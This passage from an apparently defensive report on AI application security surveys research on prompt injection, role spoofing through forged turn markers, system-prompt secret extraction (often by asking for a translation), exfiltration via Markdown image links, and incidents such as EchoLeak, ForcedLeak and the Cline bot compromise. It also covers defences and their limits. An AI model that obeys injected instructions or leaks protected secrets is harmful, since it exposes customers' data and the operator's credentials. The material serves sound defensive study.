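Companies that run open models on their own servers can't assume that this happens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a common program for serving models, converts marker characters inside a tool result into the reserved token. The researchers gave models identical tool results containing a forged turn that asked for a harmful action, with the markers encoded as either reserved or ordinary tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate was 98.2% with reserved tokens and 39.7%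 with ordinary ones. On GLM-4.5, it fell from 71.5% to 11.1%. On Qwen3-8B, it fell only from 84.8% to 75.3%, because the model could still recognise the forged turn from the wording of its markers.

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and publishes software for them, offers a setting that encodes outside text as ordinary tokens. The setting covers only markers that a model's configuration declares as special. Zhan and colleagues found that it misses tool markers in 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models. This gap matters because tool results are the main way outside text reaches an agent. Even where the setting worked, an attacker who searched for substitute spellings came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the original success rate.

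### Keeping the roles in separate fields

The obvious remedy for flattening is to use the provider's role fields. The shop would put its standing instructions in the system field and the customer's message in the user field, and return the order record as a tool result. The provider's software would then add the real markers. If a customer typed an imitation marker, it should reach the model as ordinary text.

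In principle, this lets the model identify every sender with certainty. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the model only has to find the last reserved token and read the role after it. They tested whether current models do so by placing an imitation user turn inside a tool result. They also measured how often each model carried out the same request for the real user, since models refuse some requests no matter who makes them.

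In simulated office work, GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of requests when they came from the user and 47.8% when they came from the forged turn. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6% and 29.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 was best at telling the two apart, carrying out 34.8% of the user's requests and 22.0% of the forged ones. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, the forged turn worked more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it worked 72.5% of the time. The researchers let the attacker insert any characters, some of which an application could have filtered out. Still, the attack worked well against recent models with correctly separated roles.

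Edelman and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. In ordinary training data, a short request nearly always comes from a user and a block of structured data from a tool, so a model can infer the sender from style and layout without checking the reserved token. Models rely on different clues, so a good forgery includes both fake markers and misleading content. Fake markers often fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than fake markers did.

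The serving software always has the true role of each piece of text, so it can compare that role with the one the model assigns. Edelman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the assigned role of each token from the model's internal activity. If the classifier identifies part of a tool result as a user's message, the software can raise an alarm. The classifier separated clean from forged text almost perfectly. It requires access to the model's internals, so the shop would depend on its provider for it. It also can't catch an injection that doesn't imitate another role.

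Putting a rule in the system field doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it over conflicting text either. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) collected about 1.9 million replies from 14 open models for *Position, Role or Label?*, moving the same instructions between positions and roles. They placed a policy at the start of the system message and conflicting text later. Among replies that followed one of the competing instructions, the Qwen models followed the policy between 6% and 42% of the time, and two open models from OpenAI followed it 63% and 76% of the time. When the task involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a labelled user message in the same position. This may be because tool definitions also sit in the system message, next to the policy.

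These were disagreements between one-line instructions, with no attacker, and closed models may behave differently. Still, the results support the earlier suggestion that the shop try repeating its refund rule near the end of the prompt. Placing the policy after the competing text raised its success by 20 to 48 points on the Qwen 3 models. An attacker can exploit the same effect by putting an injection at the end of a long document. The assistant is also unlikely to report the problem, since at most 2.9% of replies mentioned a conflict or hedged.

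### Instruction hierarchy training

OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024 to teach models which source to obey. *IH-Challenge*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, defines it precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of role *i*, counting down from system to developer, user and tool. Then *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any response satisfies both, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁. Each role can narrow the set of responses that the roles above it allow, but the model ignores an instruction that would rule out all of them.

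If a customer asks the shop's assistant to answer in French, the model should comply, because no higher instruction forbids it. If the customer asks for a refund outside the policy, the model should follow the policy, because no response can satisfy both. But the definition gives tool text the lowest priority, whereas the vendor ranking in the first section gives it no authority. Suppose the policy lets the assistant choose between a refund and a voucher, and the delivery note contains an instruction to give the refund. No higher instruction rules that out, so under this definition the model should follow the note. A gap in the developer's rules can therefore let an injection through even if the model follows the hierarchy perfectly.

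Guo and colleagues trained a model on simple rules that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote a message that conflicted with the rule, tried it on the first model and revised it based on the result. The first model earned a reward when its reply followed the rule. It could have scored well on many tasks just by refusing anything that mentioned a password, so some tasks penalized unnecessary refusals. Without those tasks, helpfulness in safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

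The training raised the average robustness of GPT-5 mini from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the model, with bonuses for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. A second check on the model's output reduced this to 7.1%. Answer quality fell slightly, with the trained model's answers beating those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%. The attackers mostly tried to break simple rules, so the shop can't assume that a refund policy with several conditions would hold up equally well.

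*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on prewritten conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed a system rule over a user's request 84.6% of the time, and a user's task over instructions in a tool result 69.6% of the time. Scores on the second kind of conflict varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 100% and Qwen 3 235B at 5.4%. Models did worst on instructions that changed the form of the answer, such as its language, resisting them 49.8% of the time on average. They resisted instructions to take unauthorised actions 77.7% of the time. This gap is roughly what one would expect if models follow tool text whenever it seems compatible with the user's request, but the reason may instead be that they have had more training against harmful actions.

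A perfect score against prewritten attacks doesn't mean a model will resist better ones, and the newer Claude Opus models often obeyed the forged turns that Edelman and colleagues used. Training may also protect a model only against the kind of attack it includes. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist imitations of a user's style, and it did, but it still accepted forged markers in Qwen's own format. Training it against forged markers didn't protect it against imitations of style.

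### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a design intended to work more like a parameterised database query. The developer supplies the instruction and the data as separate inputs. A front end joins them with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. It repeats the deletion until none remain, because removing one marker can bring together the pieces of another.

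The model still receives one sequence, so it has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example included data, they added a second instruction to the data, sometimes after a fake answer and fake markers, and trained the model to ignore it. The front end can guarantee that outside text contains no real markers, but only training makes the model ignore an instruction in the data.

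On Llama 7B, copying the application's own markers worked 96% of the time against an undefended model and never against StruQ. StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less, with little or no loss of output quality. Automated attacks did better. StruQ reduced the success rate from 97% to 9% for attacks that a second model wrote for each case, but only from 97% to 58% for an attack that used the model's internals to find an effective string of apparent nonsense. An outside customer could not run that last attack directly against a closed model, but it gives an idea of the worst case.

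Some of the same researchers then developed *SecAlign* (2024), which keeps the markers and the filter but changes the training. Each training example pairs a response that follows the trusted instruction with one that follows the injected instruction, and the model learns to prefer the first. With this training, optimised attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often as they did against StruQ. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper about attacking such defences, gives SecAlign's original result against the nonsense-string attack as a success rate close to 0%.

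*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), an outside evaluation, tested versions of Llama 3 8B that the developers had released and could not reproduce the near-zero rates for optimised attacks. It also found lower answer quality, with StruQ's answers beating the original model's in only 36.42% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Attackers who adapt to a defence have broken other published defences too, as a later section describes. Both methods require retraining the model, so a shop that rents its model from a provider can't add them itself.

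### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, doesn't require retraining the model. The application changes how outside text looks before inserting it in the prompt, and tells the model what the change means. It can put delimiters around the text, insert a chosen character throughout it, or encode it in different symbols. An attacker who learns a fixed delimiter can forge the closing one, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the marked area. An inserted character is harder to get around, because the application also adds it to the attacker's words, including any forged delimiters. Encoding changes the text the most, but the model must be capable enough to decode it.

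All three depend on the model following the accompanying explanation, so spotlighting is a model-reliant defence. Tests of warnings without the marking give a rough idea of how much such an explanation can help. In IH-Benchmark, average resistance to instructions in tool results rose from 63.4% with no warning to 69.3% with a short one and 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B barely changed. The benchmark did not adapt its attacks to the warnings. The next section covers a comparison of nine defences under sustained attack.

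Even perfect marking would not protect the shop from false claims, because the model can correctly identify where a claim came from and still treat it as true.

### Untrusted text inside a mock tool result

Tool results rank lowest in the instruction hierarchy, so a developer might try to reduce the influence of outside text by presenting it as a tool result. The application writes a conversation in which the model has supposedly called a tool, and puts the untrusted text in the result. This is possible with any provider that supports tools. In an early experiment in the SecAlign paper, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 1% of the time. That is encouraging, but the experiment used one model and a simple attack.

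In May 2026, Gros and Gleave tested the idea more thoroughly, using seven models as judges to mark maths answers, score replies from one to ten, or choose the better of two replies. An attacking model wrote a text for each arrangement of the prompt and revised it over seven rounds, based on how often it worked. The researchers ran this search 18 times per arrangement and tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions.

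In 60 comparisons between prompts with and without the mock tool result, attack success was higher with it in 29 and lower in one, and the rest were inconclusive. The effect was clearest in the maths task. For GPT-5.4, average attack success was 28% with everything in one user message, 43% with the judge's instructions in the system field and 60% with the answer in a mock tool result. A warning in the system prompt reduced it to 2% without the mock tool, but with the mock tool and the same kind of warning, it was 63%.

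Gros and Gleave suspect that models trust tool results because these are usually true in training. A search result or calculation is often more reliable than anything the user says. Many of the successful attacks exploited this trust by claiming that another system had already checked the answer. The hierarchy ranks sources by whose instructions count and doesn't cover whose facts to believe.

The test covered only judging tasks, used one fixed text for every question, and mostly ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with medium reasoning, attack success with the mock tool fell from 97% to 27%. The drop is encouraging, but the attacks were found by searching against the model without reasoning, and a new search against the model with reasoning might find more successful ones.

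The shop is at risk because a tool result mixes the company's facts with the customer's words. If a customer wrote a delivery note saying that a manager had approved a refund, the assistant would receive it alongside a genuine order number and payment status. The assistant doesn't need the note to decide on a refund, so the software can leave it out.

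## Secrets in the prompt and the limits of defensive wording

Leaving text out of the prompt also protects the company's own information. Suppose the shop's managers and customers use the same assistant, and the developer wants to let managers approve larger refunds. The quickest way is to put a code in the system prompt and tell the assistant to lift the limit for anyone who types it, but never to reveal it. A customer who gets the assistant to reveal the code anyway can then use it to get a larger refund.

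Security researchers call this system prompt leakage, meaning that a model discloses its system prompt or something in it.

### What developers put in a system prompt

A developer can add a line to the system prompt in a minute, and the model will receive it on every call. Developers may put credentials there because the assistant needs a key to use another system. They also put access rules there because writing "only managers may do this" is easier than building a login check.

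OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* lists four kinds of content that an outsider could exploit: credentials and technical details, internal rules, the criteria for refusing requests, and user roles and permissions. An attacker may be able to use a stolen credential without going back through the assistant. The other three mostly help an attacker plan. For example, a customer who learns that a shop's staff review only refunds above forty pounds can split a large claim into several small ones.

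The earlier advice to write precise rules therefore has a drawback, because an outsider learns more from a precise rule than from a vague one. This doesn't matter if the rule is already public, like the refund policy on the shop's help site, but the review threshold stops working once customers know it.

In one of OWASP's examples, a bank's chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its prompt. OWASP warns that an attacker who reads the limit could get around it. But knowing the limit doesn't remove it, so the attack would work only if the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce it. Elsewhere in the entry, OWASP likewise treats the disclosure as secondary to the main fault, which is delegating authorisation to a model or storing credentials where the model can read them. It also points out that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application and seeing what it refuses.

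There is little public evidence of outsiders getting working credentials this way. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents. In two of them, users extracted the system prompts of Microsoft's Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI in 2023, but the prompts contained rules of behaviour and, in Bing's case, a codename. The third exposed 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, but the cited source is about an exposed database.

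A 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were vulnerable to prompt extraction, as cited in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026). Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions.

### How OWASP widened the category

In 2025, OWASP said that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. The 2026 edition of its Top 10 keeps that position but renames the category Hidden Context Exposure and moves it from seventh place to eighth. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, defines hidden context as information that an application gives the model but that is not meant for users. Hidden context includes the system prompt, tool descriptions and policy text.

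The wider definition matters for the shop because its software inserts the whole order record into the prompt. If a staff member has added a note to the record that the customer may be committing fraud, the assistant receives it, and the customer can try to get the assistant to repeat it. A developer who checked only the system prompt would miss this.

Invicti reports that OWASP now treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. Leaked rules help an attacker target an injection, and leaked tool descriptions show which actions are worth trying to trigger. OWASP rates the severity from informational to critical, depending on what the exposure leads to. It tells practitioners to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable".

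### Why "never reveal this" is not access control

Access control checks whether someone may have information before a system releases it. When a customer logs in to the shop's website, the software looks up that customer's orders and leaves everyone else's in the database. But the model receives the manager's code on every call, no matter who is chatting, along with an instruction to withhold it. The model also can't verify who is asking, because it receives only text.

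Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini tested how often models break such an instruction in a project they named Nevan. They gave each of 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, a system prompt containing a random 16-character code. The prompt told the model never to reveal the code, including through poetry, translation, riddles or games, and not to confirm guesses. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code. The agent could read the models' replies, but the researchers' software blacked out the code wherever it appeared and reported to the agent whether the attempt had succeeded. An attempt succeeded only if a reply contained the exact code.

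The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 346 models that could be tested, or 86%. Another 17 could not be tested, some because they handled only audio. The agent also obtained the code from four models released after the researchers had finalized their list, for a total of 300.

At least 272 of those 300 successes took a single message. In about four out of five, the agent made an ordinary request to translate, paraphrase, reformat or otherwise edit the instructions. The model complied and copied the code with the rest of the text. The system prompt had explicitly forbidden translation, but these models apparently didn't apply that rule to requests to translate the instructions themselves, and the study did not investigate why.

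Of the successes, 170 involved a language other than English, which was French in 119 cases. The agent tried French first and moved on from each model once it had the code, so French isn't necessarily the most effective language.

The "eight in ten" figure gives every model in the catalogue equal weight, whether it is an obscure role-playing model or a market leader. The 50 models that kept the code secret include all the GPT-6 models in the catalogue, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. After the easier models had revealed the code, the researcher directed about 2,700 more conversations, which produced only one more success. So the newest models from the largest companies are clearly better at keeping the code secret. But other recent models, including Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4, revealed it, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, even though the earlier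 GPT-5 had not.

Even so, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues stress that a model which kept the code has withstood only the techniques they tried. Claude Opus 5 was another of the 50, yet in the role-spoofing experiment described earlier it obeyed forged user turns about as often as real ones. The researchers also noticed that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which had kept the code, behaved in a way that might let an attacker work it out indirectly. The results may not carry over exactly to real secrets, because the prompt never said what the code was for, and a model might guard something labelled as a bank password more carefully.

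### Nine defences against an attacker that learns

Deep and colleagues studied what happens when developers add more protection and the attacker keeps trying. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code much like the shop's code for managers. The prompt also gave the assistant a name and five general instructions.

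The attacker was a separate system that also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It sent ten messages per round, starting with random choices from a library of more than 40 strategies. A program scored every reply, and the attacker used the scores to plan the next round. It rewrote the five best messages, looked for patterns in what the assistant had refused, and tried strategies it had neglected.

Each of the three secrets added 0.30 to a reply's score if it appeared exactly, ignoring capitalization. The assistant's name added 0.10, and every sequence of seven or more consecutive words from the system prompt added 0.05. Deep and colleagues counted any score above zero as a leak and 0.90, the value of all three secrets together, as a critical one. They stopped each run at the first critical leak or after 500 rounds. The table shows the results, with the unprotected prompt included for comparison.

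| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The system prompt alone | Whole prompt leaked by round 9 |
| Input screening | A list of patterns and a second model check each message | Critical leak at round 39 |
| Security rules | The prompt forbids revealing credentials | Critical leak at round 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's text as data | Critical leak at round 84 |
| Stated hierarchy | The prompt ranks its own rules above the user's | Critical leak at round 247 |
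| Repeated rules | The security rules appear at the start and end of the prompt | Critical leak at round 277 |
| Output filtering | Code blocks replies containing text from the system prompt | No recorded leak in 500 rounds |
| All of the above | | No recorded leak in 500 rounds |
| All except output filtering | | 23 small leaks in 5,000 attacks |

The defences that failed usually failed suddenly. For many rounds, the attacker got nothing or a fragment of an instruction, and then a single reply contained nearly everything. After 25 rounds, repeated rules had allowed only one minor leak in 250 attacks, yet they later failed completely.

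The successful attacks resembled those in the Nevan study. Asking for the prompt outright tended to fail, even when the attacker claimed to be an auditor. Setting a programming task that needed the real prompt as input worked better. Some attacks asked the model to use a secret without stating it, which a rule against revealing secrets doesn't clearly forbid. The attacker countered delimiters and the stated hierarchy by burying the rules under large amounts of plausible text.

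These results are good evidence that each kind of defensive wording can fail, but weak evidence about which lasts longest. The paper reports repeated runs only for the two arrangements with an output filter, and a single run can end early or late by luck. If every defence had a 1% chance of failing in each round, about a third of runs would end by round 39, and about 8% would last beyond round 250. The chance won't stay constant against an attacker that learns, but the example shows that a developer can learn little from a gap between 49 and 84 rounds, or between 247 and 277.

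*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also found that defensive wording gave uneven protection when four small open models faced two automated attacks. Placing protective instructions before and after the user's message cut the rate of exact extraction from 0.73 to 0.28 for GPT-2 under one attack, but only from 0.95 to 0.90 for Qwen 2.5.

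In the last arrangement Deep and colleagues tested, which used every defence except the output filter, the highest score in 5,000 attacks was 0.10, too low to include even one of the secrets. This complicates their claim that the findings prove a model can't protect itself. Layers that had each failed alone kept the secrets safe when combined, at least in that run. The combination also included input screening, so the result can't be attributed to the wording alone. Deep and colleagues also write in one passage that all nine arrangements ended in complete disclosure, which contradicts their results.

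The main runs also used only one model, now well behind the newest, with its safety filters turned off so that they would not obscure the effect of the defences. Deep and colleagues also tested three models with their normal safeguards on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, in replies that contained all three secrets. These runs used the unprotected prompt, so they do not show how well defensive wording works on those models. Each model also attacked itself, so Claude could have taken longer either because it defends well or because it attacks badly.

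Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools several times. This conflict of interest is a reason to discount the paper's advice to keep sensitive AI systems away from the public until a product like Swept AI's has checked them. It is less of a reason to doubt the finding that secrets leak, since the university researchers behind Nevan found the same with different methods.

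### Why the output filter recorded no leaks

The output filter is the only single defence in the experiment with no recorded leaks. Deep and colleagues ran it three times for 500 rounds each, and did the same with all the defences combined. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but that figure probably covers only one of the two arrangements, because six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000.

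Finding no leaks in 15,000 attacks confirms that the filter's code worked, but it can't show that no information got out. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring program then searched the remaining replies for text from the system prompt, so the filter had already removed almost any reply that would have counted as a leak. If the attacks were independent, this result would normally put the true leak rate below about 0.02%, but that estimate isn't reliable here because the experiment counted only text from the system prompt as a leak.

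Deep and colleagues concede that both programs miss paraphrases, indirect disclosures, and secrets that the model has encoded or spelled out one character at a time. Their attacker sometimes obtained information without the model printing a secret, by comparing how it refused different questions. An attacker could similarly learn from a visible block that the reply contained something protected.

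The scoring also limited what the attacker could learn, because it used scores to choose which messages to develop and a reply containing an encoded secret scored zero. The attacker adapted over hundreds of rounds against the other defences, but with the filter in place every reply scored zero, so even if it had found an encoding that worked, it would have had no signal to continue. A fairer test would give the attacker credit for any reply from which a person or program could recover the secret.

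Nayan and colleagues tested a similar filter alongside other defences. Without a defence, the attacks recovered the exact prompt at a rate of 0.73 to 0.95, depending on the model and attack. The filter reduced this to between 0.00 and 0.19. The researchers also measured how close the recovered text was in meaning to the real prompt, on a scale where 1 is identical. The filter lowered this score less, from a range of 0.81 to 0.99 down to a range of 0.33 to 0.63. Unrelated texts can have some similarity by chance, but the best defences in the same test lowered the score to 0.25 or less, so much of the meaning was still getting past the filter.

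*PSM* (2025), a paper on making prompts harder to extract, tested a filter that blocked any reply containing five consecutive words of the system prompt. Attacks succeeded more often when they asked for the prompt in other languages. In one set of results, the success rate rose from 3% to 48%, with a second model judging whether the content had leaked.

An exact filter suits a secret that is a distinctive string, such as a password, because the company knows what to look for and an honest reply shouldn't need to contain it. It doesn't suit the shop's forty-pound review threshold, because blocking every reply that mentions forty pounds would disrupt ordinary conversations. The filter must also run on the company's own servers. Deep and colleagues mention companies that keep their prompts in code running in the customer's browser, and an attacker could switch off a filter there.

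A more flexible filter could look for leaked meaning. *PromptKeeper* estimates how likely the model was to produce a given reply and compares this with the normal range for harmless tasks. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes it as a leading example of output detection. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, it kept exact extraction at or below 0.01 and similarity at or below 0.22. But it needs probabilities from the model, which a business renting the model may not be able to get. Deep and colleagues suggest using a second language model to look for paraphrases, provided that users can't influence that model. This would be hard to guarantee, because the attacker helps shape the reply that the second model judges.

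Another approach replaces the written system prompt with a set of numbers that has the same effect on the model but can't be read by people. This protects the wording, but it too requires more access to the model than most of a provider's customers have. The model would still follow the prompt's rules, so an attacker could learn about them from its behaviour.

### Detecting extraction from the pattern of questions

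A company can also check for extraction attempts before the model replies. Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard to do this. It reads only the user's messages, so it can work with any model, including one the company rents.

A small language model first scores each message by itself and blocks obvious attempts. AdvGuard then compares each remaining message with earlier ones in the same session and links it to the most similar one if they are similar enough. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request produces a growing cluster of linked messages. AdvGuard scores each cluster *C* by adding up the strengths of its links, *s*(*C*) = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of messages *i* and *j*. If a statistical test finds that a cluster's score is unusually high, a neural network examines how its messages are connected. This last step is meant to distinguish an attacker from an honest customer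 editing a letter, who can also produce a large cluster. If the network decides that the cluster is an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

In streams where one message in ten came from an attack, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the legitimate ones. It also kept exact extraction at or below 0.01 against automated attacks that could adapt to its refusals.

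Real traffic would contain far fewer attacks than the test did. If the shop received 10,000 messages a day and ten of them were extraction attempts, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms and at most ten correct ones. Since AdvGuard ends the session when it raises an alarm, many of the false alarms would cut off a customer with a genuine question.

AdvGuard examines linked messages only once a cluster contains 30 of them, whereas nearly all the successful attacks in the Nevan study took one message. The shop would depend on the initial check to stop a single-message attack. That check caught at least 95% of attacks in one experiment, but only 69% when the researchers tested it on streams that included real conversations. All the attacks used to test the check were in English, while more than half of the successful attacks in the Nevan study involved another language.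 An attacker could also spread messages over several accounts, which AdvGuard does not link. Nayan and colleagues argue that this would make extraction slower and more expensive, which is true of attacks that need many attempts.

### What belongs outside the prompt

None of these measures is necessary for a secret that the model never receives. The assistant usually doesn't need the secret to do its job. To issue a refund, for example, it only has to produce a request with an order number and an amount. The software that carries out the request can then add the payment service's key.

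| What the shop needs | What a developer might put in the prompt | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the payment service | The service's key | The software adds the key after the model has asked for a refund |
| Larger refunds approved by managers | A code that lifts the limit | Managers log in, and the software checks their role |
| A maximum refund | An instruction not to exceed it | The refund service rejects larger amounts |
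| Review of suspicious claims | The threshold for review | The software sends claims above the threshold to staff |
| Notes about suspected fraud | The complete order record | The software removes the notes before it fills the slot |

OWASP recommends this kind of separation for permissions and other critical controls, because ordinary code applies the same check every time and leaves a record for auditors. Where users need different levels of access, it advises running separate agents, each with only the permissions its task requires. The shop could therefore give managers their own assistant and leave the customers' assistant without permission to issue larger refunds. The next section covers such limits on tools.

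The maximum refund can still appear in the prompt so that the assistant can explain it to a customer. If the customer talks the assistant into requesting more, the refund service will reject the request. The shop should write this line of the prompt as though customers will read it.

A company may also regard the wording of its prompt as valuable, perhaps because it spent months refining it. It can't move that wording out of the prompt, but it could consider an output filter and extraction detection, which can make copying slower and more expensive. A distinctive canary in the prompt can also reveal a word-for-word leak. A competitor who only needs a paraphrase will be harder to stop.

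## Retrieved documents, tools and limits enforced in code

A manipulated reply harms the shop only when the shop's software acts on it, for example by issuing a refund the model requested or sending the shop's data to an outsider. Developers can therefore block many of these losses in ordinary code, even after an attacker has fooled the model.

### From a planted sentence to a loss

Suppose the shop builds a second assistant for its staff, who use it in a web browser. It can search every order, read incoming email and draft replies. An attacker places a small order and writes an instruction in the delivery note. Nothing happens until an employee, perhaps weeks later, asks the assistant to list the late deliveries. The software fetches the matching orders, including the attacker's, and inserts them into the prompt. The prompt now contains both the attacker's instruction and the names and addresses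 of dozens of customers.

If the model follows the note, it can do harm by requesting a tool call, such as an email to an outside address. An assistant with no tools can also leak data, because it can write links. Chat windows usually convert Markdown into formatted text, links and images. A web address can carry extra data at the end, just as the address of a search results page contains the search terms. The injected instruction can therefore tell the model to write an image link that points to the attacker's server and ends with the customers' details. The employee's browser requests the image to display it, and that request sends the details to the attacker. An ordinary link works only if the employee clicks it.

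### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Data theft by injection needs all three. An outsider needs the untrusted text to give the model an instruction. If the model has no access to private data, the attacker can distort its reply but has nothing to steal. If the system has no way to send data out, the model may copy private data into its reply, but only the employee using it will see that data.

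A developer can check this condition by listing what the application is connected to, without estimating how often the model obeys an injection. The combination is easy to create by accident. Connecting a mailbox gives an assistant access to both private messages and text written by strangers, and permission to send email lets it pass private data to outsiders.

Routes by which data can leave a system are also easy to miss. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes a demonstration against Rovo, an AI agent from the software company Atlassian. An indirect injection sent tickets and internal documents to PromptArmor's server, despite a customer's organisation-wide controls on web search. An administrator who had set those controls could reasonably have thought that they would stop data from leaving this way.

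The condition covers only data theft. A fraudulent refund requires neither private data nor a link to the attacker's server, because the harm is the payment itself. An attacker can exploit the customer assistant this way if it reads untrusted text and has a tool that moves money.

### Four incidents and their causes

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how different kinds of faults combine. In the table, a prompt fault lets outside text act as an instruction. A permission fault gives the model access or powers that the task doesn't need. An ordinary software fault is one that could occur in a program without a language model.

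| Case | Prompt fault | Permission fault | Ordinary software fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | A stranger's email joined private files in the prompt | The model could use all of that material in any answer | Link and image controls had gaps | Demonstration |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | Text from a public form joined an employee's request | The agent could look up unrelated customer records | The list of trusted sites included an expired address | Demonstration |
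| Cline, 2026 | A stranger's issue title went into a bot's prompt | Any GitHub user could trigger a bot that ran commands | A shared cache and weak handling of credentials | About 4,000 downloads of an altered package |
| Instagram account recovery, 2026 | None established | The bot could start a password reset at an address the requester supplied | No check that the address belonged to the account | At least 20,225 accounts compromised, by Meta's count |

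Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, explain how an attacker could extract data from it with a single email. The email got past Microsoft's injection classifier, and Copilot later retrieved it along with private material. The model then wrote an image link in a less common form of Markdown, which the filter for outside links missed. Browser rules limited where Copilot could load images from, but they allowed a Microsoft Teams address that would pass the request on.

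Some of the barriers that failed were ordinary code. Microsoft could close those gaps completely, but it could only make the model less likely to follow the instructions in the email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and that the company finished its patch in May. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which reflects what an attacker could have done. There was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Microsoft also said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported.

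In September 2025, Noma Security, a company that tests AI systems, disclosed ForcedLeak, a vulnerability in Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce. Businesses that use Salesforce can put a form for potential customers on their website, and the answers go into the customer database. Noma's researchers put instructions in one of the form's fields. When an employee later asked Agentforce to deal with the enquiry, the agent collected other customer records and put them in an image address. Salesforce restricted such addresses to a list of trusted sites, but the domain registration of one listed site had expired. The researchers bought the domain for about five dollars, which let them receive the data at an address Salesforce still trusted.

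The security vendor WitnessAI describes the same route in a Microsoft product. Through ShareLeak, a 2026 flaw, text in a SharePoint form could make an agent email customer data to an attacker. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, says that people exploited flaws of this kind in Microsoft and Salesforce agents "in practice". This is weak evidence of real victims, because the entry's explanation is AI-generated and "in practice" could also describe a researcher extracting data in a demonstration.

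The clearest case of an indirect injection with real consequences involved Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. On December 21, 2025, Cline set up a bot to sort issues, the problem reports that people file on the code-sharing site GitHub. The bot ran on Anthropic's Claude, could execute commands and responded to issues from any GitHub user. An attacker could therefore put instructions in an issue's title and have the bot carry them out.

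The bot ran in a temporary environment and had no permission to change Cline's source code. But Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker could combine the injection with a weakness in a shared cache, where one automated job leaves files for another to use. A job with few permissions could then affect a job that held the credentials for publishing Cline's software. The researcher Adnan Khan published the flaw on February 9, 2026. Eight days later, somebody used it to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machine of anyone who updated during the next eight hours.

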